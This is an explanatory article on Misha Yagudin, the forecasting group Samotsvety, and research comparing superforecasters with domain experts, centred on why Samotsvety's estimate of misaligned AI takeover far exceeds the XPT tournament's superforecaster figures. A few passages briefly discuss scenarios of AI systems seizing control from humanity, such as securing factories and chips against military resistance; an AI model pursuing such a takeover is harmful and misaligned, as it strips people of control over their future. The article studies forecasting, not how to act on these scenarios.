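# Misha Yagudin on superforecasters versus domain experts in AI risk estimation

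## Who is Misha Yagudin, and who are the forecasters and experts being compared?

Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events with unusual accuracy. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI. In September 2022, Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) taking control from humanity by 2100 at 25%.

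Misha Yagudin started Samotsvety with Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, and he was one of the eleven members whose answers went into its AI forecasts. He also runs Arb Research, a consultancy he founded in 2021 with Gavin Leech, who holds a doctorate in AI from Bristol. Arb works mainly on forecasting, AI and pandemic preparedness, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In March 2022, Yagudin and Leech, whose username is technicalities, published *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the evidence on whether skilled forecasters beat experts.

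Yagudin had ties to effective altruism before either group existed. In 2019 he defended an EA Russia project to give books to winners of mathematics olympiads, and described approaching the organisers about it. In October 2021 he wrote a report with Sempere and Lifland on prediction markets for the lending platform Upstart. According to Samotsvety's archive, in March 2022 he contributed to the group's estimate of a 24 in a million risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the following month.

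Readers can't tell from the AI forecasts what Yagudin himself thinks the risk is. The 25% is the group's figure, and Lifland, who surveyed the members and wrote the post, published aggregates and ranges without naming the other members beside their answers.

### Superforecasters, Samotsvety and the experts

The term "superforecaster" comes from a series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo (2019) recounts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that five teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events less than a year away. Each year the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, named the top 2% of its participants superforecasters and had them work together in elite teams.

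Forecasters chosen for their past results may have been lucky, in which case their accuracy should fall back towards the average on new questions. In the discussion under the Arb review, Yagudin quoted the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that the superforecasters instead became more accurate after their selection. He raised the same concern about a study of a tournament at FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, which reported impressive scores for the tournament's own "superforecasters". Yagudin asked whether the researchers had selected and evaluated them on the same data.

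Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor, still awards the title of superforecaster. The best performers on Good Judgment Open, its public forecasting site, can qualify based on "accuracy, quality, and other factors", according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*. Candidates must have answered at least 100 questions on the site, a rule that a commenter copied into the prediction market *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*.

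Samotsvety recruited less formally. Its three founders began as a team on the forecasting platform CSET-Foretell, then invited people with very strong records and sensible comments, mostly from Good Judgment Open and a few from other sites. Some came through social connections, and Lifland acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism. Of the sixteen members in Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, whose profiles date mostly from May 2023, eight hold Good Judgment's superforecaster title. Four of those eight were among the eleven who made the AI forecasts. None of the three founders holds the title, although the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Samotsvety quotes on its front page, called the team "some of the best superforecasters in the world". Molly Hickman, one of the eleven, also worked on the XPT data for FRI, which organised the tournament.

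Domain experts are people with professional or research knowledge of the subject, and each study draws its own sample. The XPT had 89 experts on various risks, about 30 of whom answered the AI questions as AI specialists. About five of Samotsvety's AI forecasters also had some background in the field, including Alex Lyzhov, a doctoral student in machine learning, and Lifland, who had done undergraduate research on making AI systems robust to attack. Most members had at least read a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity, and the group worked through it over several weekly meetings.

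The founders disagreed about how much to learn from experts. Lifland gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers because he thought most of them don't see forecasting very powerful AI as their job and hold incoherent views about it. Yagudin was more receptive. In the discussion of the AI forecasts, he wrote that one survey of researchers who work on language had surprised him because only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important problem in their field. This result moved him somewhat away from short timelines and high risk.

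### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, write it as b = (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. One who gives it 60% scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it does not.

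Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance, and says so, has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, where lower is better. Saying 100% instead raises it to 0.20. If p is the probability a forecaster believes and f is the one they state, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p.

Good Judgment uses a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast scores 0.5 rather than 0.25. Comparing scores from different sites therefore requires checking which scale each one uses. Even on the same scale, forecasters get better scores on easier questions.

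Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they assign 70% happen about 70% of the time. In *Superforecasters*, Karvetski (2021) compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 users of Good Judgment Open on the same 108 questions. The superforecasters' forecasts differed from the actual frequencies by 1.4 percentage points on average, and the users' forecasts differed by 6.8. Events to which the users gave an average chance of 0.4% happened 6.5% of the time. Karvetski wrote the paper for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. The comparison group was members of the public who chose to take part, so the result doesn't show how superforecasters compare with experts.

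A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Getting a better Brier score depends on calibration and on telling wet days from dry ones.

### How Samotsvety combines its forecasts

For the AI questions, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest forecast, then took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Suppose five members answer 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%. Dropping the 1% and the 90% leaves three forecasts, which the formula p/(1 − p) converts to odds of about 0.053, 0.25 and 1. Their product is about 0.0132, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is about 0.236. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.236/(1 + 0.236), or about 19%.

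The arithmetic mean of 5%, 20% and 50% is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds is lower, at 19%, because it works on ratios, so a step from 5% down to 1% counts for much more than a step from 50% down to 46%. The method is consistent, since combining the chances that the event will *not* happen gives 81%. But a single forecast of 0% would make the result zero, and trimming the extremes protects against only one such answer. The XPT write-up instead reports medians, which would give 20% for these three forecasts.

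### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

The XPT included questions about two of them. *AI catastrophe* means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *AI extinction* means AI reduces the human population below 5,000.

*Existential catastrophe* is broader than extinction. Hadshar quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which also includes futures where people survive but can never recover or decide their own course. *Misaligned AI takeover* means that AI systems with unintended goals take control from humanity, whether or not anybody dies.

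If an AI disaster killed 15% of the world's people within a year, and society later recovered under human government, it would count as an AI catastrophe but as none of the other three. A permanent takeover that killed no one would be a misaligned takeover and, on Ord's definition, very probably an existential catastrophe, but both of the XPT's questions would resolve "no". A person could therefore consistently give a high probability for Samotsvety's question and low ones for the XPT's.

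The questions also have different conditions. Samotsvety's takeover question was conditional on no other catastrophe occurring before the arrival of AI capable of advanced planning and strategic awareness. A separate question, about the chance of existential catastrophe from AI, was conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. AGI here means roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour. This second question covered every existential catastrophe that AI might cause, with or without a misaligned takeover.

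### Samotsvety's record, and the claim that it beats superforecasters

Samotsvety became known for its forecasts on CSET-Foretell, a platform launched by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and later renamed INFER. The platform's questions covered technology policy, economics and public opinion. Yagudin's profile, now on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site, includes questions on the Pentagon's spending on AI research contracts, Americans' opinion of China and the opening price of GameStop stock.

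The platform ranks forecasters by relative Brier score, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains as accuracy compared with the crowd. A negative score is better than the crowd's. Yagudin did better than the crowd on the Pentagon question (−0.040) and worse on one about remote jobs for software engineers (0.077). The leaderboard adds up scores across questions, and by that total his team won both of the first two seasons. The 2021 figures differ between an earlier version of Samotsvety's *Team achievements* and the current one, perhaps because more questions had resolved.

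| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not listed |
| 2021, earlier version | −2.43 | −1.039 | 0.064 |
| 2021, current version | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The Arb review reports in a footnote that a team including Yagudin finished with a relative Brier score four times better than the "top forecaster" team's. Technicalities and colleagues used this result to argue that top forecasters vary a good deal and that the bar for joining them may be low. The ratio should not carry much weight, because a team can build a fourfold lead by answering more questions. A team that beats the crowd by 0.02 on each of 50 questions totals −1, while the same edge on 200 questions totals −4. Nor does a fourfold lead mean a quarter of the error. The ratio to the second-best team in 2021 was 2.3 in the earlier figures and 3.7 in the current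 ones. The team's two clear wins in a row are better evidence of skill than any of these ratios.

Samotsvety's members also have strong individual records. Yagudin finished seventh in the first season and third in the second. His Brier score on Good Judgment Open was 0.185, about a third lower than the median of 0.275, and all twelve members who list a score there beat the median. These scores call for some caution because Samotsvety invited people partly for having them, which is the same problem Yagudin saw in the FFI study.

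Lifland made a stronger claim in the September 2022 post, where he ranked Samotsvety's aggregates above an aggregate of superforecasters as a guide to AI risk. He admitted to bias but said he was "pretty confident based on personal experience". When a reader asked whether he meant only AI, he said he meant forecasting in general, and probably AI especially.

Lifland's best evidence was the INFER leaderboard, where he, Yagudin and Sempere held three of the top four places and no superforecaster did better. He added two cases in which he had said in advance that the superforecasters were overconfident. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, they put the chance of no invasion at 84% and Lifland put it at 55%, giving Brier scores of 0.71 for them and 0.30 for him. During the Delta wave of COVID-19, they gave a 14% chance that the seven-day median of new cases would pass 140,000 and a 2% chance that it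 would pass 210,000. The median peaked at about 150,000. Lifland thought the 2% was absurdly low, but the median never passed the higher threshold, so the superforecasters scored almost perfectly on that question. Lifland himself called the case weak evidence.

One commenter objected that anyone who looks for a group's obvious mistakes will find some, even with an elite group, and that a proper comparison would need a set of questions fixed in advance. The commenter had found the COVID question easy at the time and at first attributed the superforecasters' miss to lack of effort, but later thought it most plausible that people had different information in mind, so superforecasters could have got the question wrong even while trying seriously. A superforecaster in the discussion agreed that his colleagues do not always try as hard as they could, since nothing rewards them for researching every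 question in depth. If so, Samotsvety's advantage may come partly from spending more time on the questions rather than from greater talent.

Lifland accepted the point about selection. He noted that most superforecasts are private and that he had looked at the public dashboard on perhaps 25 to 50 days over several years, with about five forecasts showing at a time. He said he would be excited to see a tournament between Samotsvety and the superforecasters.

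## Do skilled forecasters beat experts? What Yagudin and Leech found

By 2022, many people in effective altruism believed that generalists with good track records predict better than specialists. Leech and Yagudin checked the evidence and posted their review on 6 March that year. The work took 2.1 person-weeks, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for it.

They began with a few leads, including the Good Judgment Project's papers and a disease-forecasting project run by Johns Hopkins and the forecasting company Hypermind. From there they followed references, looked through researchers' home pages and searched Google Scholar for terms such as "superforecasters" and "wisdom of crowds". They also looked for studies of things people often predict, such as sports, elections, the Oscars and the economy.

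In their review, Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public, which they called almost trivial because people who forecast regularly follow the news more closely and try harder. They were 95% confident that skilled forecasters beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies on whether skilled forecasters beat experts, and most were poorly analysed or hard to check. In some studies the experts had aims other than accuracy, and in others there were too few experts to produce a good combined forecast.

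A crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members, so comparing a crowd of forecasters with a single expert favours the forecasters even if they are no more skilled. Leech and Yagudin wanted studies that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and they found only one.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. A later version quoted by Kokotajlo puts the margin at "25 or 30 percent", and in 2017 Mellers and colleagues wrote that superforecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts by roughly 30%. When Leech and Yagudin looked for evidence for the claim, they found an unpublished 2015 paper by IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues.

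Goldstein's analysts made their forecasts on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at $0.60, the implied chance of the event is about 60%. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the intelligence community ran such a market on its classified network from 2010 to 2020. About 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, trading in points rather than money to avoid conflicts of interest. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters instead used prediction polls, in which each person states a probability and the organisers combine the answers.

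The comparison covered 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and Good Judgment's best method scored 0.15, which is about 35% better. That method, "All Surveys Logit", combined recent forecasts from some of the project's poll participants. It gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and more promising results on psychological tests, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%.

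This last step, called extremising, makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project with Mellers, imagines several advisers who all arrive at 70% by different routes, one of them through code-breaking. Since each has separate grounds for thinking the event likely, the combined probability should be higher than 70%. One way to extremise is to square the odds. A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33, and squaring them gives 5.44, a probability of about 84%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.02. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.71, so extremising helps only when the crowd has been too cautious.

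The analysts' forecasts had no such treatment. Good Judgment's forecasters had no access to the secret information the analysts could read, but they did about as well as the analysts when they traded on their own prediction market. Leech and Yagudin later put the forecasters' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. The simple average of the forecasters' answers was notably worse than the analysts' market.

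The 35% figure had two further problems. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results, so its performance may be partly due to luck. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of it. The scoring rule also gave people a reason to overstate the chance of any event that would close a question early. Good Judgment used this rule to reward its poll participants, but both markets used a different one.

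Leech and Yagudin were 85% confident in their reading of the study, including the view that polls generally beat prediction markets when few people trade and little money is at stake. The disease-forecasting project shows how much the method of combining forecasts can matter. On 54 of its questions, the plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, while the full algorithm, using the same forecasts, scored 0.245, a 26% improvement.

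But a market's price already moves with the latest information, so it is not a plain average. Atanasov and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared a prediction market with team-based polls over a large multi-year competition and found them statistically tied. They also found that small, elite crowds beat larger ones in general. The tie weakens the case that the analysts lost because they used a market, although a thinly traded classified market may perform worse than the one they studied.

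In the comments, Tim Oliver suggested other explanations for the gap, including the $150 gift cards that Good Judgment's forecasters received for a year's work. He also suggested that the analysts could have been misled by a tendency to trust information more because it is secret. Yagudin replied that the methods of combining forecasts were "likely partly" responsible, and that the existing research probably couldn't support a firmer claim.

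### The correction

The review at first said that superforecasters had outperformed the intelligence community in Goldstein's study. Oliver pointed out that All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin initially defended the wording by quoting Mellers and colleagues, whose account he considered more authoritative than his own, and by arguing that the best of so many methods must be at least as good as a pool of superforecasters.

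Yagudin and Leech decided to revise the post, and Arb emailed Good Judgment Inc. On 14 March 2022 Yagudin reported that the company had confirmed the study had no superforecaster-only pool. He added that he and Leech knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market. The review now credits "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method".

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two senior staff at Good Judgment, published their own account a few weeks later and admitted that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. They showed that Goldstein's full results couldn't have been the source of the claim in Ignatius's 2013 newspaper article, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when it appeared.

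They offered an indirect comparison instead. In the year after Goldstein's study, superforecasters had their own prediction market, which did not differ significantly in accuracy from All Surveys Logit on the same questions. Since All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market the year before, the superforecasters' market might have beaten it too. This is some evidence in superforecasters' favour, and it doesn't depend on giving them a better method of combining forecasts. But the comparison combines results from different years and questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally accurate.

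### Were the analysts experts?

Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting for government, doubted that the study tested expertise. Intelligence analysts specialise, but the tournament's questions covered many subjects and participants chose which ones to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from normal work. Leech agreed that the study was weak evidence either way. He said the review was "just resetting the table", because people had been using the study as strong evidence that forecasters beat experts.

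The analysts who used the market may also have been better forecasters than their colleagues. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, notes that they were a small, self-selected part of the workforce, probably people who like making forecasts and are comfortable with numbers. If they were better, the market's results overstate how well intelligence analysts forecast as a group, although Ruhl's objection suggests the results understate their ability as specialists.

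An earlier comparison had found the market more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. But the researchers had to ask readers to turn the reports' wording into probabilities, and the readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. Mandel found that readers who were better forecasters also extracted better forecasts from the reports, so it is hard to tell how accurate the reports themselves were.

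Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research in the review didn't include superforecasters. He also thought setting them against experts was the wrong approach, because combining the two gives the best results. Ruhl likewise valued forecasting platforms mainly as a way to identify experts worth listening to, since a track record is better evidence of this than a doctorate.

### Forecasters and health professionals

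Leech and Yagudin considered the disease-forecasting project the best study they had found. For *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (2021), Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues recruited 562 volunteers to answer 61 questions about 19 diseases between January 2019 and March 2020. Participants predicted, for example, how many US states would report high levels of flu. Public-health professionals made up 54% of the participants. Another 132 participants were skilled forecasters whom Hypermind had vetted over several years, and only five of them worked in public health.

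Seven of the top ten forecasters on the leaderboard had a health-related profession, and the other three were Hypermind forecasters without one. The winner was one of the five people who were both public-health professionals and vetted forecasters.

An unpublished extension of the paper adds a comparison of the two groups as crowds, in which the forecasters were about 3% more accurate. Leech and Yagudin concluded that the groups had performed similarly. They later reported that experts with forecasting experience did best. They also noted that the project may understate forecasters' usual advantage, because all the experts had volunteered to forecast. An epidemiologist who would never enter such a contest might do worse.

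### Tetlock's "dilettantes"

Much of the scepticism about experts goes back to Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over almost 20 years, Tetlock asked specialists to divide ten points between three possible outcomes of political and economic events. Collins summarises the results in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts, who typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, did barely better than if they had given every outcome a one-in-three chance, and worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward. They were no better inside their own field than outside it.

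When Leech checked Tetlock's book in April 2022, he found that the "dilettantes" in the main experiment were people with doctorates forecasting outside their precise area. Tetlock doesn't define the word until the last appendix. The only real novices were Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts. Readers often take the book to show that well-informed amateurs match experts, and Leech had remembered it that way too. Yagudin had already judged the book unsuitable for the review because nobody had yet identified any skilled amateur forecasters when Tetlock ran the study. Tetlock himself has called using the book to dismiss expert opinion on Brexit a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

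Specialists clearly beat generalists in some of his later data. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) discuss forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They measured how well the forecasts separated the countries that did from those that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Specialists scored 0.98 over five years and 0.97 over 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On whether countries' borders would change, neither group was consistently better, and both became less accurate over time.

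The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested as an explanation that expertise should help most where causes are regular enough for specialists to learn, but not so obvious that everyone sees them. The path to a nuclear weapon has fairly well-defined requirements, whereas borders change for many local reasons.

The nuclear result depends on only three countries that acquired weapons: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Specialists gave them an average chance of 71% to 75% over 25 years, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%. Specialists also gave Iran 52%, slightly more than generalists did. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists would have lost their lead if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons and prompted its neighbours to follow, and that the result could be a fluke. The generalists seem to have been professionals rather than people with proven forecasting records, so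 the study doesn't test superforecasters.

### When selected non-experts won

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found that people chosen for their accuracy had a clear advantage. Nearly 10,000 online workers had done a simple task under 18 conditions that differed in payment or other motivation. The researchers showed forecasters the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. The forecasters included 208 academic experts in economics and psychology, as well as doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and online workers.

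As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects better than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the conditions. Experts who were more senior, more cited or had published on the topic were no more accurate than other experts. Forecasters who were accurate on one condition tended to be accurate on the rest, especially among the non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope used this, along with measures of effort and confidence, to select the most promising forecasters, then tested the selection on separate data. The top 20% of undergraduates and doctoral students were 15% more accurate than the experts when compared as individuals. The best online workers only matched the experts.

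They explain this by saying that non-experts vary more. The average non-expert knows less than the average expert, but the best judge more accurately, and a short test can find them. Applying the same selection to the experts improved their accuracy by less. This is better evidence for skilled forecasters than Goldstein's study, because it doesn't depend on how anyone combined the forecasts. Still, the winning group included doctoral students in economics, who were hardly outsiders, and all the questions concerned one short online task, where an economist's training may help much less than it does elsewhere.

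### A small advantage, and an exception for AI

Leech and Yagudin returned to the question on 7 March 2023 in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Leech describes it on his website as an elaboration of their earlier work. By then they were somewhat more favourable to forecasters, writing that the best ones "seem slightly better than domain experts". They saw good reason to suspect an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probabilistic forecasting.

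The change rested on limited new evidence. Leech and Yagudin pointed out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had beaten a panel of experts at predicting US COVID-19 cases and deaths. But Metaculus users had been slow to expect the invasion of Ukraine. They did not put its probability above 50% until mid-February 2022, although US intelligence had been warning of it since early December. Otherwise the essay relied largely on the studies behind the review. In a footnote, Leech and Yagudin said the research still revealed little about whether top forecasters beat top experts.

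They also gave a practical reason to consult forecasters even if they are no better than experts overall. Anyone can check a forecaster's record, but it is hard to tell which expert predicts well, so a policymaker may be choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert. Like Hatch, they recommended combining the two.

On AI, Leech and Yagudin leaned towards experts in their 2022 review. They thought that in complex fields such as machine learning there "could be significant returns to expertise", and that it might be better to look beyond generalists to competent machine learning professionals who are excited about forecasting. They plainly meant this as a tentative suggestion and gave it 40%, but the "could" and "might" make it unclear exactly what the 40% applies to.

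Their main reason was that predicting how performance will improve with scale, or which new abilities will emerge, requires understanding the subject. They also doubted that generalists had been shown to beat experts even in fields where accuracy is easy to check. Finally, they hoped that involving machine learning researchers would make the profession less hostile to forecasting. The 2023 essay made a similar exception for extremely technical subjects such as research mathematics, where outsiders may not understand the question.

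Under the proposal, Leech and Yagudin would still have chosen the practitioners by their forecasting track records. They gave a 33% chance that the bar for matching the best forecasters was low, requiring only expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly. They said the exact figure depended on what counts as a low bar and on how good trained forecasters such as Hypermind's are. In October 2022 Yagudin added a comment quoting a new paper's finding that asking forecasters about their expertise did not help predict who would be accurate. How often people updated their forecasts and how their answers compared with the consensus were more useful guides.

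## Why did Samotsvety put AI risk so much higher than the tournament's superforecasters?

In September 2022, six months after the review, Yagudin and ten other members of Samotsvety answered five questions about AI. Lifland took two of them from his review of the book *What We Owe the Future*, and the other three came from the FTX Foundation, a philanthropic funder.

Lifland also published separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. He hoped this would reduce concerns about in-group bias. The main results from Samotsvety were:

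| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The members disagreed enormously, but even the lowest takeover estimate, 3%, was higher than the superforecasters' median for either AI disaster in the XPT. Lifland's estimate was 35%.

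In October 2024 six Samotsvety members estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, which Samotsvety combined into about 10%. One member gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within the decade, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance if it did not, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. This member counted wars fought with AI as well as takeovers. A million deaths is roughly one eight-hundredth of the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe, so the estimate is weak evidence about the larger risks.

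### What the tournament found

FRI recruited 169 people for the XPT, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. Over four stages, they answered up to 59 forecasting questions, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade their teammates. FRI paid them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. On questions about dates after 2030, it rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say.

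The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. Superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance, almost twice their figure for AI catastrophe. Yet when FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, both gave AI the largest share.

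### How much do the different outcomes explain?

Samotsvety's 25% is 66 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction but only 12 times their figure for catastrophe. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which outcome is compared, and neither XPT question covers a takeover that leaves most people alive.

The superforecasters' reasons also applied more to extinction than to takeover. Several teams argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult, because people live on remote islands and in isolated villages that an AI would have little reason to attack. That is no reason to doubt that AI could take control and leave those villages alone. Some added that the world's armed forces would fight back while the AI was still trying to secure factories and computer chips, which is a reason to doubt a takeover too.

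FRI didn't ask the XPT superforecasters for their probability of misaligned takeover, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But the superforecasters would have needed to consider takeover about twelve times as likely as AI catastrophe to match Samotsvety.

### Did Samotsvety simply expect AGI sooner?

FRI surveyed XPT participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, using almost the same definition of AGI as the FTX Foundation. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and AI experts in the XPT gave it 20%. Samotsvety had given it 32% by 2042.

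The superforecasters gave much higher figures for a looser definition of AGI. About 30 of them estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree that AGI existed. According to Hadshar, their median probabilities were 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) used a different test, in which an AI has to pass as human under hostile questioning. Forecasts from eight Samotsvety members averaged 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The two groups were close on whether AGI would arrive this century, but Samotsvety expected it much sooner.

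Samotsvety (2023) had raised its forecasts slightly since September. Members had spent more time using the latest AI systems and had begun thinking through progress year by year, though some still gave substantial weight to more sceptical methods. The post lists individual answers without names, so Yagudin's timeline is unknown too.

### Risk once AGI exists

A rough calculation can separate the effect of timelines from the effect of views about what AGI would do. It multiplies two probabilities, the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and the chance of disaster if it does.

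Samotsvety gave no forecast for AGI by 2070, but a straight line between its 32% for 2042 and 73% for 2100 gives about 52%. Multiplying this by its 38% chance of existential catastrophe given AGI gives about 20%. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if that happens, which multiply to 0.13%. Samotsvety's estimate is therefore about 150 times higher. Its higher chance of AGI by 2070 accounts for a factor of 4, and its higher estimate of the risk given AGI accounts for a factor of 38.

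The superforecasters' 0.13% estimate would have risen to 0.52% if they had adopted only Samotsvety's timelines, and to about 5% if they had adopted only Samotsvety's view of the danger. The interpolation matters little, because even if Samotsvety had been certain of AGI by 2070, timelines would have contributed a factor of less than 8.

The superforecasters did treat early AGI as a reason for more concern. Those who answered the second survey had given a median extinction risk of 0.225% during the tournament, below the 0.38% for all superforecasters. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their median rose more than fourfold, but only to 1%.

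The calculation's main weakness is that the two forecasts cover different outcomes. Samotsvety's 38% covers any existential catastrophe and has no deadline, while the superforecasters' 1% covers only extinction by 2100. Superforecasters gave AI catastrophe 5.6 times the probability of AI extinction, so a crude correction multiplies their 1% by 5.6. This cuts the factor for risk given AGI from 38 to about 7, which is still larger than the factor for timelines. A later deadline also narrows the gap, because superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200. Together, the two corrections cut the factor to about 2, which is smaller than the factor for timelines. They probably overcorrect, since humanity could recover from many disasters that kill 10% of people, but they show how much the result depends on which outcomes are compared.

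The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions, so comparing them avoids the problem. The experts put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 20%, about 1.5 times the superforecasters' 13%, and the chance of extinction given AGI at 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%. Their disagreement about timelines therefore again explains the smaller part of the gap in their estimates of AI risk.

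One superforecaster who took part put more weight on capabilities, guessing that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. Many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

### Selection, reading and effort

Some Samotsvety members came from effective altruism, where concern about AI is common. The five who had not been highly engaged in the movement put the risk of AI takeover at 14%, compared with 25% for the whole group, even though they thought AGI by 2100 was slightly more likely. Involvement in the movement therefore seems to go with a higher estimate of the danger, but not with greater confidence that AGI will arrive this century. However, the 14% is based on only three forecasts, because the highest and lowest were dropped, and all five members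 had joined a group whose founders were interested in AI risk. Even 14% is more than six times the superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophe.

The same kind of selection affected the XPT's experts. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters (51% versus 19%). One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more receptive to arguments for AI risk.

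Estimates of AI risk may also reflect a more general outlook on risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Arguments specific to AI would not explain that pattern, although the tournament's superforecasters and domain experts disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

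When Samotsvety spent several weeks on Carlsmith's report, Lifland expected its members to be very sceptical, but almost all gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. The XPT's participants had to divide their attention much more, because FRI asked them to concentrate on at least 15 questions each. They worked mostly through written comments and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. Several participants later complained of low effort. One recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

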